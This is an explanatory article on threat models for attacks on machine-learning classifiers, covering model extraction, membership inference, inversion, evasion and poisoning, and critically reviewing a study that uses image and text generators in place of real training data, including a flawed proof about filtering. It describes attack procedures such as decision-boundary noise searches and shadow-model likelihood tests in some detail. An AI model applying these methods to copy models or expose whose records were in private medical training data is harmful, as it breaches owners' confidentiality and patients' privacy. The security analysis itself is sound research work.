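# Threat models for attacks on machine-learning systems: what attackers are assumed to know, and whether generative models change it

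## What a threat model states and what published attacks assume

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A classifier, one common type, takes an input such as a photograph and names the class it most likely belongs to. Companies often keep these models on their own servers and let customers submit inputs over the internet, so anyone with an account can query a model but not inspect it. Researchers have used such queries to copy models, to find out whose records were in the training data, and to produce inputs that the models get wrong. The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning.

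A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. Whether an attack succeeds depends on these assumptions, so researchers use them to judge attacks and defences. Much of the literature assumes that the attacker has data resembling the model's own training data. Such data is easy to get if the model was trained on photographs of cats, but for medical images or bank records, getting it may be the hardest part of the attack. Since about 2023, researchers have shown that general-purpose generative models, which produce images or text on request, can supply this data. Opinions differ on whether this is a new threat, an easier form of an old one or a minor change, and the disagreement is largely about what attackers needed in the first place.

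### Goal, knowledge and capability

An imaginary company has trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions from several hospitals and offers it through an online interface. A clinic uploads a photograph and receives a diagnosis. Depending on the interface, the answer may be a hard label, which names only the predicted class ("melanoma"), or a confidence vector, which gives a score for every class. The classifier is the target model, the model under attack.

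Several parties might have reason to attack a skin-lesion classifier. A rival firm might want a copy. An insurer might want to learn whether an applicant's photograph was among the training images, since that would show that the applicant is in a hospital's dermatology records. Someone preparing a fraudulent claim might want the classifier to label a harmless mole as melanoma. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 245 publications, groups such risks by the asset at stake: the training data, the trained model, or the inputs and results of predictions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a later taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups attacks by the property the attacker breaks: the availability of the service, the integrity of its predictions, or privacy.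 It puts the copying of a model under privacy, although traditional security taxonomies would more often speak of confidentiality.

Capabilities are what the attacker can do. For predictive models, the NIST taxonomy lists six: control over part of the training data, over the model's parameters, over test inputs and over the learning algorithm's source code, as well as query access and a "label limit". The label limit is a restriction, under which attackers can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. An ordinary customer of the lesion service has only query access and the choice of which photographs to upload. A useful threat model also states a query budget, the largest number of inputs the attacker can submit, because an interface that charges by the image or blocks heavy users rules out any attack that needs millions of queries.

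NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption and justify it as a way to test a system against the worst case. Their definition also includes attackers who know which defences the owner has applied. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and may only be able to query the model. Gray-box attackers fall between these extremes. They may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data, or they may have data with the same distribution as the training data.

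Under NIST's definitions, an attacker who has well-matched data therefore no longer counts as black-box. Many research papers use the two terms more narrowly, to describe only access to the model. White-box access means knowing the parameters and architecture, and black-box access means only sending inputs and seeing outputs. An attack labeled "black-box" in this sense can still depend on the attacker having a large collection of hospital photographs. The narrower usage is convenient, provided that the data assumption is stated separately. Such data is usually called auxiliary data, meaning any data the attacker holds that resembles the target's training data.

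### What each attack requires

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means training a surrogate model that reproduces the target's behaviour. The attacker collects inputs, submits them to the target and trains the surrogate on the inputs paired with the target's answers. The inputs need no labels, because the target supplies them. In the lesion example, the rival firm needs photographs, an account and a sufficient query budget, but not the model's parameters. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) review these attacks in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*. They conclude from earlier experiments that confidence scores yield better surrogates than hard labels do, and that explanations (maps of the image regions that most influenced a prediction) yield better ones still.

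Attackers extract models for different reasons, and the reason affects how plausible it is to assume that they have suitable data. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish theft, where the attacker wants the model's economic value, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a copy on which to prepare further white-box attacks. They assumed the attacker has public unlabelled images, and used a public set of 1.3 million to attack a classifier that its owner had trained on a billion proprietary ones. They considered this assumption natural for a thief, since someone who wants to use the model presumably has images to label. For other attackers, they expected progress in generative modelling to offer ways around the requirement, but left that to future work.

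An attacker can never recover a model's exact parameters from its outputs alone, because many settings of the parameters compute the same function. For example, multiplying the weights and bias feeding a certain kind of neuron by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. Extracting a functionally equivalent copy, one that agrees with the target on every possible input, can also be impractical. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks of width 3k that take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values an input feature can take (256 for an ordinary pixel). Such a network gives a non-zero response on only about one part in pᵏ of the input space, and in the worst case the attacker has to search the whole space. In practice, most attackers aim only for agreement on realistic inputs, so they need some idea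 of what those inputs look like.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the target's training data, so the attacker must already hold the record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack as a game. A challenger draws a training set from a data distribution, trains a model on it and flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same distribution. Either record comes with its true label. The attacker may query the model and draw further samples from the distribution, and must then say whether the record was in the training set.

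The attacker is allowed to draw further samples largely in order to train shadow models, which are trained on known data to show how outputs differ between members and non-members. The insurer in the lesion example would train a batch of lesion classifiers, some with the applicant's photograph and some without, and check which group the real service resembles in its answer to that photograph. A generator cannot produce the applicant's photograph, but it might produce the other images that the shadow models need.

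Model inversion reconstructs inputs, or typical examples of a class, from the target's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues stress that the results resemble members of the class but are not actual training records, so an attack on the lesion service would yield something like a generic melanoma. Recovering an individual record requires much more knowledge; in one method they cite, the attacker knows every other record in the training set. White-box inversion uses the model's parameters, and black-box inversion uses its answers to queries. Auxiliary data helps with both. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) observe that the best inversion methods apply directly when the attacker has enough auxiliary data, and they propose generating more when the attacker has too little.

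Evasion is changing or creating an input so that the target misclassifies it. With white-box access, the attacker computes how each pixel affects the model's error and adjusts the pixels accordingly, often too slightly for a person to notice. With black-box access, the attacker can estimate the same information from repeated queries, using confidence scores where the interface returns them and hard labels where it does not. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Neither approach requires training data, so the only data the fraudulent claimant needs is a photograph of the mole. Data becomes important when queries are scarce or impossible, because the attacker may then have to train a surrogate model. The attacker prepares the altered image on the surrogate and submits it in the hope that the same alteration fools the target (a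 transfer attack).

Poisoning is altering training data to change the resulting model's behaviour. Above all, the attacker needs access to the training set, which a customer of the lesion service lacks unless the company retrains its classifier on uploaded photographs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in some training images and later adds it to a test image to trigger the desired diagnosis, so they need control at both stages. Clean-label attacks don't require control over labels, which would matter if dermatologists labelled every new photograph themselves. Convincing lesion images could help a poisoner, but they would not provide access to the training set.

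The requirements differ enough that a tool for making realistic inputs would help with some of these attacks far more than with others.

| Attack | Data the attacker usually needs | Access the attacker usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Unlabelled inputs suited to the target's task | Outputs for many queries |
| Membership inference | The record in question and its true label; often, data for shadow models | Outputs for that record |
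| Inversion | Often, auxiliary data | Parameters, or outputs for many queries |
| Evasion | The input to be altered; data for a surrogate where queries are scarce | Parameters, outputs or a surrogate |
| Poisoning | Examples to insert or modify | Power to alter training data; for backdoors, test inputs as well |

### How researchers score an attack

Two measures dominate the work on extraction. Write f for the target model, f̂ for the surrogate, and take N test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Then

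Accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Fidelity = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the surrogate classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which surrogate and target agree, including cases where both are wrong.

A surrogate can be more accurate than its target and still often disagree with it. Suppose that the lesion service classifies 850 of 1,000 test photographs correctly and a surrogate classifies 900 correctly. If the surrogate's 100 errors fall on different photographs from the target's 150, the two models agree on only 750. The surrogate would suit a thief who wants a good diagnostic tool, but not an attacker on reconnaissance, because a copy that corrects the target's mistakes is a poor guide to them.

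Perfect fidelity is rare even when the attacker is assumed to know a lot. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had the complete training data and the hyperparameters, and the best surrogate reached 93.4 per cent fidelity. A score in the low nineties may therefore be closer to the practical ceiling than it looks, at least for models like the one in that study. Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues define it relative to a chosen distribution of inputs, and note that an attacker preparing evasion would care about agreement on slightly perturbed inputs, whereas membership inference calls for natural data, including outliers. A surrogate trained on generated images of clean, textbook-like lesions might agree with the target on similar images but diverge from it on blurred phone photographs.

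Some papers also report transferability, the extent to which altered inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the target. It is the natural measure for an attacker who extracts a model in order to evade it, but published values are hard to compare because papers permit alterations of different sizes, and larger alterations transfer more easily whatever the quality of the surrogate. In the 12 papers for which Oliynyk and colleagues collected the details, the maximum permitted alteration ranged from 0.01 to 0.90.

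Membership inference needs a different kind of measure. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the false-positive rate very low, for instance at 0.1 per cent, and reporting the true-positive rate at that setting. If the insurer checks 10,000 applicants, none of whom is in the training data, the attack wrongly flags about ten of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and about a thousand at 10 per cent. At the higher rate, a flag is close to worthless as evidence that an applicant is in the training data.

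An attack's average accuracy does not show whether it can identify anyone reliably. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1 per cent of users and guesses at random on the rest; the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time on any user. Their average accuracy is identical, but the first is a serious breach for the people it identifies and the second is useless. The researchers also tested a simple real attack, which predicts membership whenever the model's error on a record is low. On a classifier they trained on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, it reached an average accuracy of 60 per cent. Among the 1 per cent of images on which it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it found no members.

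Their own method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), makes fuller use of shadow models. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and others without it, and notes the confidence p that each assigns to the record's true class. The transformation log(p/(1−p)) converts these confidences into values that roughly follow two bell curves, one for models trained with the record and one for models trained without it. The attacker then queries the target, computes how much more likely its value is under the first curve than under the second, and concludes that the record was in the training data if this ratio exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate. LiRA succeeded about ten times more often than earlier attacks at low false-positive rates, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that it is still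 widely regarded as the state of the art among black-box attacks at those rates.

According to *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), the LiRA attacker builds the shadow models using information about the data distribution, the training algorithm and the target's architecture. That makes the attacker gray-box by NIST's definitions, although LiRA can still be described as "black-box" in the sense that it never accesses the target's parameters. To mount the attack at full strength, a customer would first need a good collection of lesion photographs and a fair idea of how the company trains its models, which the company might not realize from the label "black-box" alone.

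### Data knowledge in research on extraction

Oliynyk and colleagues give the most detailed account of what extraction research assumes about the attacker's data, which they divide into four levels. Original data comes from the same distribution as the target's training data. For the lesion service, this would be more photographs from the same hospitals. Problem-domain data fits the task but has a different distribution, as lesion photographs from a foreign clinic with different cameras and patients would. Non-problem-domain data, such as ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, does not fit the task. At the fourth level, the data-free attack, the attacker trains the surrogate without any real data.

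The boundaries between categories of attacker data are not firm. Researchers commonly split a public dataset in two, train the target on one half and give the other half to the attacker. Some would call the attacker's half original data, while others would reserve that term for the training set itself. Oliynyk and colleagues call it original data because the two halves are much closer to each other than typical problem-domain data is to either. A supposedly unrelated dataset may also contain some of the target's classes, and a real attacker might benefit from the same accidental overlap. The boundary of the data-free category is even more contentious, because a pretrained generator may itself encode information from real data.

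Of 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, the review examines the 47 on image classifiers. Few of them stated a threat model explicitly, and some experiments did not follow the one stated, so the reviewers inferred most of the assumptions from the experimental set-ups. They sorted the papers by three kinds of attacker knowledge: the four data levels, the type of output (labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients) and whether the surrogate shares the target's architecture. They found no work on a quarter of the 24 possible combinations and at most three papers on more than half, while three combinations had nearly ten papers each.

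This makes it hard to tell which attack is best. Oliynyk and colleagues hold that two extraction attacks are comparable only if they assume the same knowledge, and even the most common combination of assumptions (hard labels, non-problem-domain data, a different architecture) appears in at most 11 papers. An attack with more queries or a better surrogate may simply have started from better data.

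Problem-domain data is the least developed of the four levels, although the reviewers consider that it may be the most practical one for image classification. In the lesion example, a rival firm is unlikely to obtain photographs from the company's own hospitals, but it can probably find other lesion photographs rather than having to use pictures of cats. One likely reason for the neglect is that the two extremes are more useful for research. An attack that needs little knowledge threatens more systems, and an attack that assumes a great deal helps test defences against the worst case. An attack that assumes moderately good data is less suited to either purpose.

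The figures rest on the reviewers' own classification of loosely described experiments, and the reviewers acknowledge that other choices would have been reasonable. The research is also narrow, since 45 of the 47 papers used CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits of MNIST or the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. Attacks generally do better on the MNIST digits than on harder tasks, and one attack that uses random noise as its inputs works on the digits but fails on CIFAR-10. A count of studied combinations therefore shows what researchers have examined, but gives little indication of how exposed a medical classifier is. It also doesn't account for pretraining. Of the 47 papers, 29 do not report whether the surrogate started from pretrained weights, and a surrogate already trained on millions of photographs gives the attacker some data knowledge under any of the four headings.

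### Black-box evasion under equal assumptions

Evasion research has a similar problem, and here there is experimental evidence of how much it distorts the results. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four assumptions. The first is whether the attacker can query the target interactively before submitting the final input. The second is what the interface returns: a hard label, scores for the few most likely classes (top-k scores), or the complete confidence vector. The third is the quality of the attacker's auxiliary data, judged by whether it overlaps with the target's training distribution not at all, partly or completely. The fourth is the quantity of that data, which is sufficient if the attacker could train a useful model on it.

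At least one published attack seemed better than an older one mostly because it had access to surrogate models. ODS-RGF is an evasion attack that uses a set of surrogates to decide how to alter an image, and its inventors reported that it beat the Square Attack, a random-search method that uses none. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same resources. They used the surrogates to prepare altered images, submitted these to the target model, and ran the Square Attack only on the images that had not fooled it. This combined attack needed 117 queries on average and always succeeded. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 and succeeded in 97.7 per cent of cases, while the Square Attack without surrogates needed 2,317.

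Many commercial interfaces return top-k scores, yet the survey found only one attack designed for that setting. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to it and tested their version with only the top score visible and a limit of 100,000 queries. It clearly beat the existing method but, in most of the comparison, did worse than an attack that uses only the hard label. Attackers with more information should never do worse, since they can ignore the extra information. The result therefore reflects how little effort has gone into this setting, and a company that used the published top-k results to measure its exposure would underestimate the risk.

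The authors argue that a threat model should also include computing time. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks over a fixed number of optimisation steps, but a real attacker has no reason to keep to that number. One attack was slightly weaker than a competitor over 100 steps but overtook it when both had thirty minutes per batch of images, because it ran nearly twice as fast. The experiments are few, and the authors describe some of them as preliminary. They also concede that image classification is not a security-critical application. Even so, the results are enough to cast doubt on any ranking of attacks whose assumptions differ.

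Half of the 24 cells in Suya and colleagues' table contain no attack. The empty cells include all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant situation in practice, and give the example of an attacker who uses ImageNet against an unknown medical image classifier. Oliynyk and colleagues found a similar gap in extraction research, which makes it less likely that either finding is an artefact of how the reviewers drew their categories.

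An attacker with a general-purpose image generator would be in much the same position, able to produce any number of lesion-like pictures that only partly match the hospitals' photographs. Both taxonomies would classify this attacker differently, however. Oliynyk and colleagues would call the attack data-free, because the surrogate is trained without real photographs. Suya and colleagues count the data an attacker holds at the outset, and they record none when the attacker brings only a pretrained model.

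## The case that generative models remove the attacker's need for data

An attacker who can generate lesion photographs may not need to collect real ones. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked image and text classifiers without gathering any real data. They used one generated dataset for extraction, membership inference and inversion, and reported "comparable performance" to that of attackers who hold the target's own training data. If they are right, the lesion company can no longer rely on the privacy of its hospital photographs to protect its classifier.

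Ye and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker has data from the target model's training distribution, because that data is proprietary. Generative models, however, learn from very large datasets. Ye and colleagues give the example of DALL-E, an early OpenAI image generator, whose development they link to 400 million captioned images from the internet. They infer that a generator's training data very probably covers the training distribution of any target with a similar task. The attacker would then only have to extract the relevant part from the generator.

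### The attacker's knowledge and tools

The attacker in this threat model knows the target's task and the meaning of each class, which companies normally publish when they offer a service. The attacker also has black-box access to the target, sees its confidence vectors, and can find and query a public generator suited to the task, such as an image generator for an image classifier or a language model for a text classifier. A rival firm attacking the lesion service would need an account, an image generator, and the knowledge that the classifier separates melanomas from harmless moles.

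Ye and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's queries. Their attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier cost very little money, but it used 6,000 noisy images for each of the ten classes, which implies at least 60,000 queries. Their threat model therefore assumes that the attacker can query the classifier many times, instead of assuming that the attacker has data.

### From prompts to a training set

The attacker first prompts the generator for a set of examples of each class c. The CIFAR-10 prompt specified a single member of the class, in a realistic style and with a clear background. The attacker then submits every image to the target and discards those that the target does not assign to c.

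The second step adds noise. Ye and colleagues found that generated images have unusually distinct features, whereas those of real photographs are often indistinct, and that a surrogate trained on the generated images alone performs poorly. The attacker therefore looks for the target's decision boundary, where its prediction changes from one class to another:

1. Pick one of the remaining images of class c at random.
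2. Create N noisy versions of it whose distance from the original lies between δᵢ₋₁ and δᵢ, and submit them all to the target.
3. If the target assigns all N to class c, add them to the dataset, raise the upper limit by a fixed amount ε and repeat.
4. If the target misclassifies any of them, stop.

The dataset now contains versions ranging from barely altered to nearly unrecognisable by the target. Both the initial noise and ε need tuning. If the initial noise is too large, the search crosses the boundary in the first round and adds nothing. If ε is too large, the search locates the boundary only roughly.

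As written, this algorithm alters one image per class, so the 6,000 additional frog images would all be noisy copies of the same image. Ye and colleagues may have repeated the algorithm for many images, but they don't say so. They also don't explain how they added such noise to text, although two of their target models classify news items and film reviews.

The third step filters the data. The attacker submits the samples to the target and averages the confidence vectors of each class to obtain its centroid. For class i with nᵢ samples xⱼ, and with T(xⱼ) as the target's output for xⱼ, the centroid is

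Cenᵢ = (1/nᵢ) · Σⱼ T(xⱼ)

The attacker then measures the distance from Cenᵢ to the output for each sample of another class k, and discards samples whose distance is more than three standard deviations from the class k average (the three-sigma rule). The attacker repeats this for every pair of classes.

Suppose that the melanoma centroid is (0.95, 0.05), where the first number is the score for melanoma and the second is the score for a harmless mole. A typical mole image with the output (0.04, 0.96) is about 1.29 from this centroid, while a borderline one with the output (0.45, 0.55) is only 0.71 away. If the average distance is 1.29 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the filter removes the borderline image. The second step is meant to produce images of this kind, so the two steps may partly undo each other.

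### One dataset for three attacks

For extraction, the attacker trains a surrogate on part of the filtered dataset and tests it on the rest. If the surrogate is less accurate than the target, the attacker adjusts the training or generates more data. Ye and colleagues argue that the dataset contains some information about the target because the images that the target misclassified are missing. But it contains little, because the target's label for every remaining image is the class that the attacker asked for, so the dataset contains no examples of the target's mistakes. The target influences the dataset only by determining which images the attacker keeps and how much noise they contain.

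For membership inference, the same surrogate serves as a shadow model. The attacker knows which generated images were in the surrogate's training set and records its confidence vectors for both members and non-members. The attacker then trains a second classifier to distinguish the two groups using these vectors and the true labels, and applies it to the target's output for the record being tested. The insurer in the lesion example would then need only one real lesion photograph, the applicant's. The method works only if outputs for members and non-members differ in much the same way in a model trained on generated images as in one trained on real photographs.

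For inversion, the attacker submits each generated image to the target and trains another model to reconstruct the image from the confidence vector the target returns. Given the vector for an unknown input, this model estimates the input. To reconstruct a photograph uploaded by a clinic, the attacker would therefore first have to obtain the confidence vector that the service returned to the clinic.

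Ye and colleagues say that all three attacks also work with hard labels, but report no results for this setting. They consider extraction unaffected because the surrogate learns only from labels. The filter, however, depends on confidence scores. With hard labels, the output for every remaining image of a class is the same vector, with a one for that class and zeros elsewhere. All images of class k then lie at the same distance from the centroid of class i (the square root of two), so the standard deviation is zero and the filter removes nothing.

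The other two attacks change more. In membership inference, the attacker adds noise to the record itself until the target's label changes, and infers that the record was in the training data if the noise needed exceeds a threshold. Ye and colleagues take this test from earlier work, and it doesn't require generated images, except perhaps to choose the threshold. In inversion, the attacker picks a random generated image of the class and treats it as representative. Ye and colleagues warn that such an image might show a rare medical condition and help someone identify the few patients treated for it. But the image comes from the generator, so it contains no information about the company's patients beyond the fact that the target assigns it to the expected class.

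### Experiments on extraction

Ye and colleagues used five public datasets: the CIFAR-10 and MNIST images, a set of 10,000 images for melanoma detection, BBC news items, and IMDB film reviews. They added a small image dataset of their own, called PET. The attacker generated images with a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion and texts with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The attacker generated between 100 and 500 samples per class, far fewer than the thousands in the original datasets, and then increased their number in the noise step.

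The baseline attackers have much more information. They know the target's architecture in all three attacks. For extraction and inversion, they also have its training set. For membership inference, they have the training and test sets combined, but don't know which records belong to which. According to the abstract, the baselines also have the target's parameters, but the descriptions of the experiments mention only the architecture, and an attacker who had the parameters would have no reason to extract the model.

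The table gives the extraction results as pairs of percentages, with the surrogate's accuracy first and its fidelity second. For the last column, Ye and colleagues trained surrogates on images of random pixels or random strings of words, which the target had labelled.

| Task | Target's accuracy | Generated data | Target's training set | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 98.1 / 97.8 | 99.0 / 99.1 | 60.7 / 61.5 |
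| CIFAR-10 | 88.7 | 82.6 / 83.7 | 85.3 / 89.4 | 38.3 / 37.6 |
| Skin cancer | 92.3 | 90.1 / 89.2 | 90.7 / 92.8 | 82.3 / 83.8 |
| BBC news | 95.5 | 87.2 / 87.7 | 90.4 / 91.6 | 74.8 / 75.6 |
| IMDB reviews | 86.7 | 80.6 / 86.7 | 85.5 / 88.6 | 62.4 / 60.9 |

The claim of comparable performance is mostly fair for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate trained on generated images classified 82.6 per cent of test images correctly, against 85.3 per cent for the baseline. The gap was 0.6 percentage points for skin cancer and nearly five for the film reviews. Small gaps mean little, because the paper elsewhere reports 80.6 per cent for what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 attack, and that two-point difference is about as large as the gap between the two attackers.

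The gap in fidelity is wider. On both the CIFAR-10 and skin cancer tasks, the surrogate trained on generated data disagreed with the target about 1.5 times as often as the baseline. This difference matters a good deal for reconnaissance but little for theft.

The attack works with different generators. With Openjourney, another image generator, the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 81.8 per cent, and with Google's language model Gemini, the film-review surrogate reached 80.2 per cent. A prompt written by an automated tool worked about as well as one written by hand. Generating more images helped, with diminishing returns. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 71.5 per cent with 150 generated images per class to 82.3 per cent with 300.

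Adding noise to the generated pictures made a larger difference than the choice of generator. When Ye and colleagues left out this step, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 80.6 to 67.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 90.1 to 81.6 per cent on skin cancer, the one medical task. The skin-cancer result is slightly worse than the 82.3 per cent that a surrogate reached with random pixels, so generated pictures had no advantage on that task without the added noise.

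If the two classes are equally common, a surrogate that always gave the same answer could not explain the 82.3 per cent. The creators of what appears to be the same image collection balanced it, according to a description reproduced in *CNN for Melanoma Detection Data* (Quishpe-Usca, Cuenca-Dominguez and colleagues, 2024). Ye and colleagues don't explain why random pixels work so well here, but a simple property, such as overall colour or brightness, may separate many of the images. Whatever the cause, a high score on this task is weak evidence that the attacker's images resemble real lesions. On the other four tasks, generated data without added noise still clearly beat random inputs.

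The experiments also lack a comparison with a classifier trained on generated images without any queries to the target. Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity is Definitely Needed*, trained such a classifier on images from Stable Diffusion, labelled only by the class names in the prompts, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. It classified 60.1 per cent correctly when they used a plain prompt, and 81 per cent when they varied the images more. The second figure is close to the 82.6 per cent that Ye and colleagues report for their attack. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different architectures and versions of the generator, but much of the surrogate's accuracy may come from the generator rather than the target.

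Measuring fidelity doesn't answer this question without the same comparison. If the target is right on 88.7 per cent of images and a second classifier on 82.6 per cent, the two must agree on at least 71.3 per cent, even if nobody trained one to imitate the other. In practice they would agree more often, because images that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for another. The reported fidelity of 83.7 per cent may therefore be partly due to copying, but the experiments don't show how much.

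### Membership inference and the meaning of "comparable"

For membership inference, the measures give conflicting results. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the attacker lowers the threshold for calling a record a member. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Each pair of numbers below lists the result for generated data first and the baseline second.

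| Task | Accuracy (per cent) | AUC | True-positive rate at a 1 per cent false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.7 / 61.6 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 1.1 / 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.6 / 79.4 | 0.54 / 0.67 | 3.2 / 3.5 |
| Skin cancer | 69.4 / 72.9 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 4.9 / 5.6 |
| BBC news | 70.3 / 74.2 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 4.4 / 5.2 |
| IMDB reviews | 67.8 / 75.8 | 0.56 / 0.67 | 3.6 / 5.2 |

An accuracy of 72.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 suggests an attack that is often right, while an AUC of 0.54 suggests one that is close to guessing. On a balanced test set, with as many members as non-members, the two figures are hard to reconcile. Let t be the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate at the threshold the attacker uses. Then

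Accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2

The ROC curve starts at (0, 0), passes through (f, t) and ends at (1, 1). If it is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards, it lies on or above the two straight lines that join these points. The area under the lines is

f·t/2 + (1 − f)·(t + 1)/2 = (1 + t − f) / 2

which equals the accuracy. The AUC should therefore be at least 0.726.

Ye and colleagues don't say whether their test set was balanced, but an unbalanced one would hardly help. They also report an F1 score of 0.69, which combines the share of members that the attack finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Together with the accuracy, this implies that 30.5 per cent of the test set were correctly identified members, 42.1 per cent were correctly identified non-members and 27.4 per cent were errors. If the ROC curve is concave, its AUC is at least about 0.72, however the errors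 divide between members and non-members.

Measured ROC curves are not always concave, so an AUC of 0.54 would still be possible if the attack separated members from non-members well at one threshold and hardly at all at others, but that would be odd. The accuracy and the AUC may instead come from different scores or different test records. The baseline figures have the same problem (an accuracy of 79.4 per cent with an AUC of 0.67), so the cause is probably the measurement, not the generated data. The experiments on dataset size also suggest this. As the number of generated images per class rose from 150 to 300, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 55.6 to 72.3 per cent, but the AUC rose only from 0.53 to 0.55.

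If the AUC figures are correct, the baseline attack on CIFAR-10 performs much better than the one using generated data, with an advantage over guessing of 0.17 compared with 0.04. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the results are much closer, with 3.2 and 3.5 per cent of members found, but both attacks are weak, since guessing would find 1 per cent there. Both used a single shadow model, whereas the strongest attacks use many.

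Another experiment supports the claim better than the main results do. With 256 shadow models instead of one, the attack on CIFAR-10 reached an AUC of 0.74 and found 24.7 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If an attack on a medical service did as well, then among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members it would correctly flag 247 people and wrongly flag ten, which would be a serious breach of privacy. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the CIFAR-10 attack found 2.7 per cent of members. Ye and colleagues tried this on only one dataset and give no figures for a baseline with as many shadow models. Here too the accuracy (80.4 per cent) is higher than the AUC should allow on a balanced test set. Even so, the result suggests that having too few shadow models limited the main attack more than the quality of its data did.

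The gap was smaller for inversion. On CIFAR-10, the target assigned 60.8 per cent of the reconstructed images to the correct class, against 67.1 per cent for the baseline, and the average squared error was 0.316 against 0.283. An inversion model trained on random pixels reached 28.5 per cent, with an error of 0.572. The error measures how closely a reconstruction matches the original input, but the percentage measures only how often the target assigns reconstructions to the correct class, which it would also do for any generated image that had survived the first step of the attack.

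### Why the proof about filtering fails

Ye and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that their filter brings the generated data closer to the target's training data. They measure the difference between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)) dx

P is the distribution of the training data and Q is the distribution of the generated data. The divergence is zero if the two are identical, and it grows when inputs that are common under P have a low probability under Q. Ye and colleagues claim that the divergence always falls when the filter removes outliers from Q.

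The claim is false whenever some of the training data resembles what the filter removes. The filter discards every sample whose output lies beyond the three-sigma limit, so the filtered distribution is zero there. If P has any probability in that region, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. This doesn't show up in the proof because it splits the integral into a removed and a retained region and leaves the infinite term out of the removed one. The proof also treats the rest of the removed region's integral as non-negative because a KL divergence is never negative, but that is guaranteed only for the integral over all inputs.

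Suppose, for example, that 98 per cent of the hospitals' photographs are clear and 2 per cent blurred, while 99 per cent of the generated ones are clear and 1 per cent blurred. If the two sets are otherwise alike, the KL divergence, calculated with natural logarithms, is about 0.004. Filtering out all the blurred generated images makes it infinite. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, can't exceed one, but it also rises, from 0.01 to 0.02.

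The claim holds if the training data has no probability in the region the filter removes, but the gain is then small. When the filter removes a share r of the generated data, the probability of everything that remains rises by a factor of 1/(1 − r), so the divergence falls by log(1/(1 − r)), or about 0.01 if the filter removes 1 per cent of the samples.

Filtering may still help the attack, since a surrogate might learn better without outliers, but Ye and colleagues report no experiment without the filter. Their other evidence is a set of plots in which the filtered CIFAR-10 classes look better separated and more like the originals. Removing borderline images should separate the classes better whether or not real photographs include such images.

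### New images of familiar classes

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the generators may have been trained on the five public datasets. If so, a generator might reproduce images from the target's own training set, which it could not do with a company's private records. To rule this out, they created PET, a dataset of frames from ten videos: three of dogs and three of birds from YouTube, and four of cats that they recorded themselves. The surrogate reached 86.1 per cent accuracy and 88.3 per cent fidelity, and they conclude that the attack generalises to unseen data.

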